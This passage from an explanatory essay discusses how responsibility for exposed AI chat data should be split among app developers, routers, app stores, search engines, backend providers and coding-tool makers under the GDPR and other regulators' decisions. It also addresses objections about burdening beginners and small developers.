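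| User | Avoid posting links to private chats, leave out other people's details where possible, and replace exposed passwords | Controls what they type and share, but not how companies store it |

The GDPR requires a processor to get the controller's permission before passing personal data to another processor. A developer cannot knowingly give that permission if a router forwards prompts to a marketplace it has not disclosed. OpenRouter removed three providers in November 2026, which shows that routers can enforce conditions on their suppliers.

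The case for holding the app store responsible is weaker, since a store doesn't operate the databases behind the apps it sells. It can't read their access rules, and a test might miss faults that affect only certain records. But Firehound found accessible data in 196 listed iPhone apps without Apple's resources. A store could start with popular apps that keep private conversations and ask each developer for two test accounts. It could then try to read one account's chats from the other, which would catch a fault like Codeway's.

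A search engine should have an even smaller duty, because it can't reliably tell a chat exposed by accident from one that somebody wanted to publish. Most of the responsibility for the Claude chats in Google's results belongs to Anthropic, because it owns the site and can tell the difference.

### Beginners, small developers and shared blame

People often object that safe defaults slow beginners down. Someone building a first app wants to see it work, and a locked database produces an error before they have learned what an access rule is. Some will give up or move to a more permissive service, so a backend company that adopts safe defaults when its competitors don't may lose customers.

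Backend providers could reduce the problem by offering an open test area that holds only invented data and requiring developers to set up access rules before inviting real users. Beginners who get an error early could also learn about the rules before anyone's chats are at risk.

Another worry is that liability would ruin small developers. At $5,000 per person, a hobbyist whose app exposed the chats of 2,000 people would owe $10 million. Damages on that scale would deter people from making useful apps, and the hobbyist couldn't pay most of the victims.

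Exempting small developers altogether would leave users unprotected, however sensitive their chats were. An app made by one person can hold thousands of medical questions. The Garante was right to reject OpenAI's argument that it had limited resources, though a company's size can still affect the size of a fine. Article 32 of the GDPR takes the cost of security measures into account, but restricting each chat to its owner takes only a few lines of code.

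South Korea's decision suggests a workable compromise. The regulator found that OpenAI had not neglected normal precautions and penalized it only for reporting late. Under the same approach, a small developer who kept the safe defaults, tested the app with two accounts and promptly reported a fault could avoid a penalty for an unforeseeable bug, while one who ignored repeated warnings about an open database would not have that defense.

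Dividing responsibility among eight parties could also let each blame the others. Suppose a coding tool creates a table for Ana's chats but sets no access rules, the backend leaves the table open by default, and the developer publishes the app without testing it. The developer blames the tool, the tool's maker cites its terms of service, the backend company points to its documentation, and Ana has no practical way to find out who is right.

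The GDPR partly solves this through joint liability. If several controllers or processors are responsible for damage caused by the same processing, Ana can claim full compensation from any one of them. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares. Ana must prove that she suffered damage, but she doesn't have to work out each company's share of the blame.

The coding tool's maker might not be held responsible, because a company that only supplied code may be neither a controller nor a processor. Holding it responsible would probably require a separate duty for companies whose tools create databases. Regulators could enforce that duty without deciding how much of Ana's harm each company caused. They would only have to create an app with the tool, store a chat in it, and check whether a second account could read that chat.
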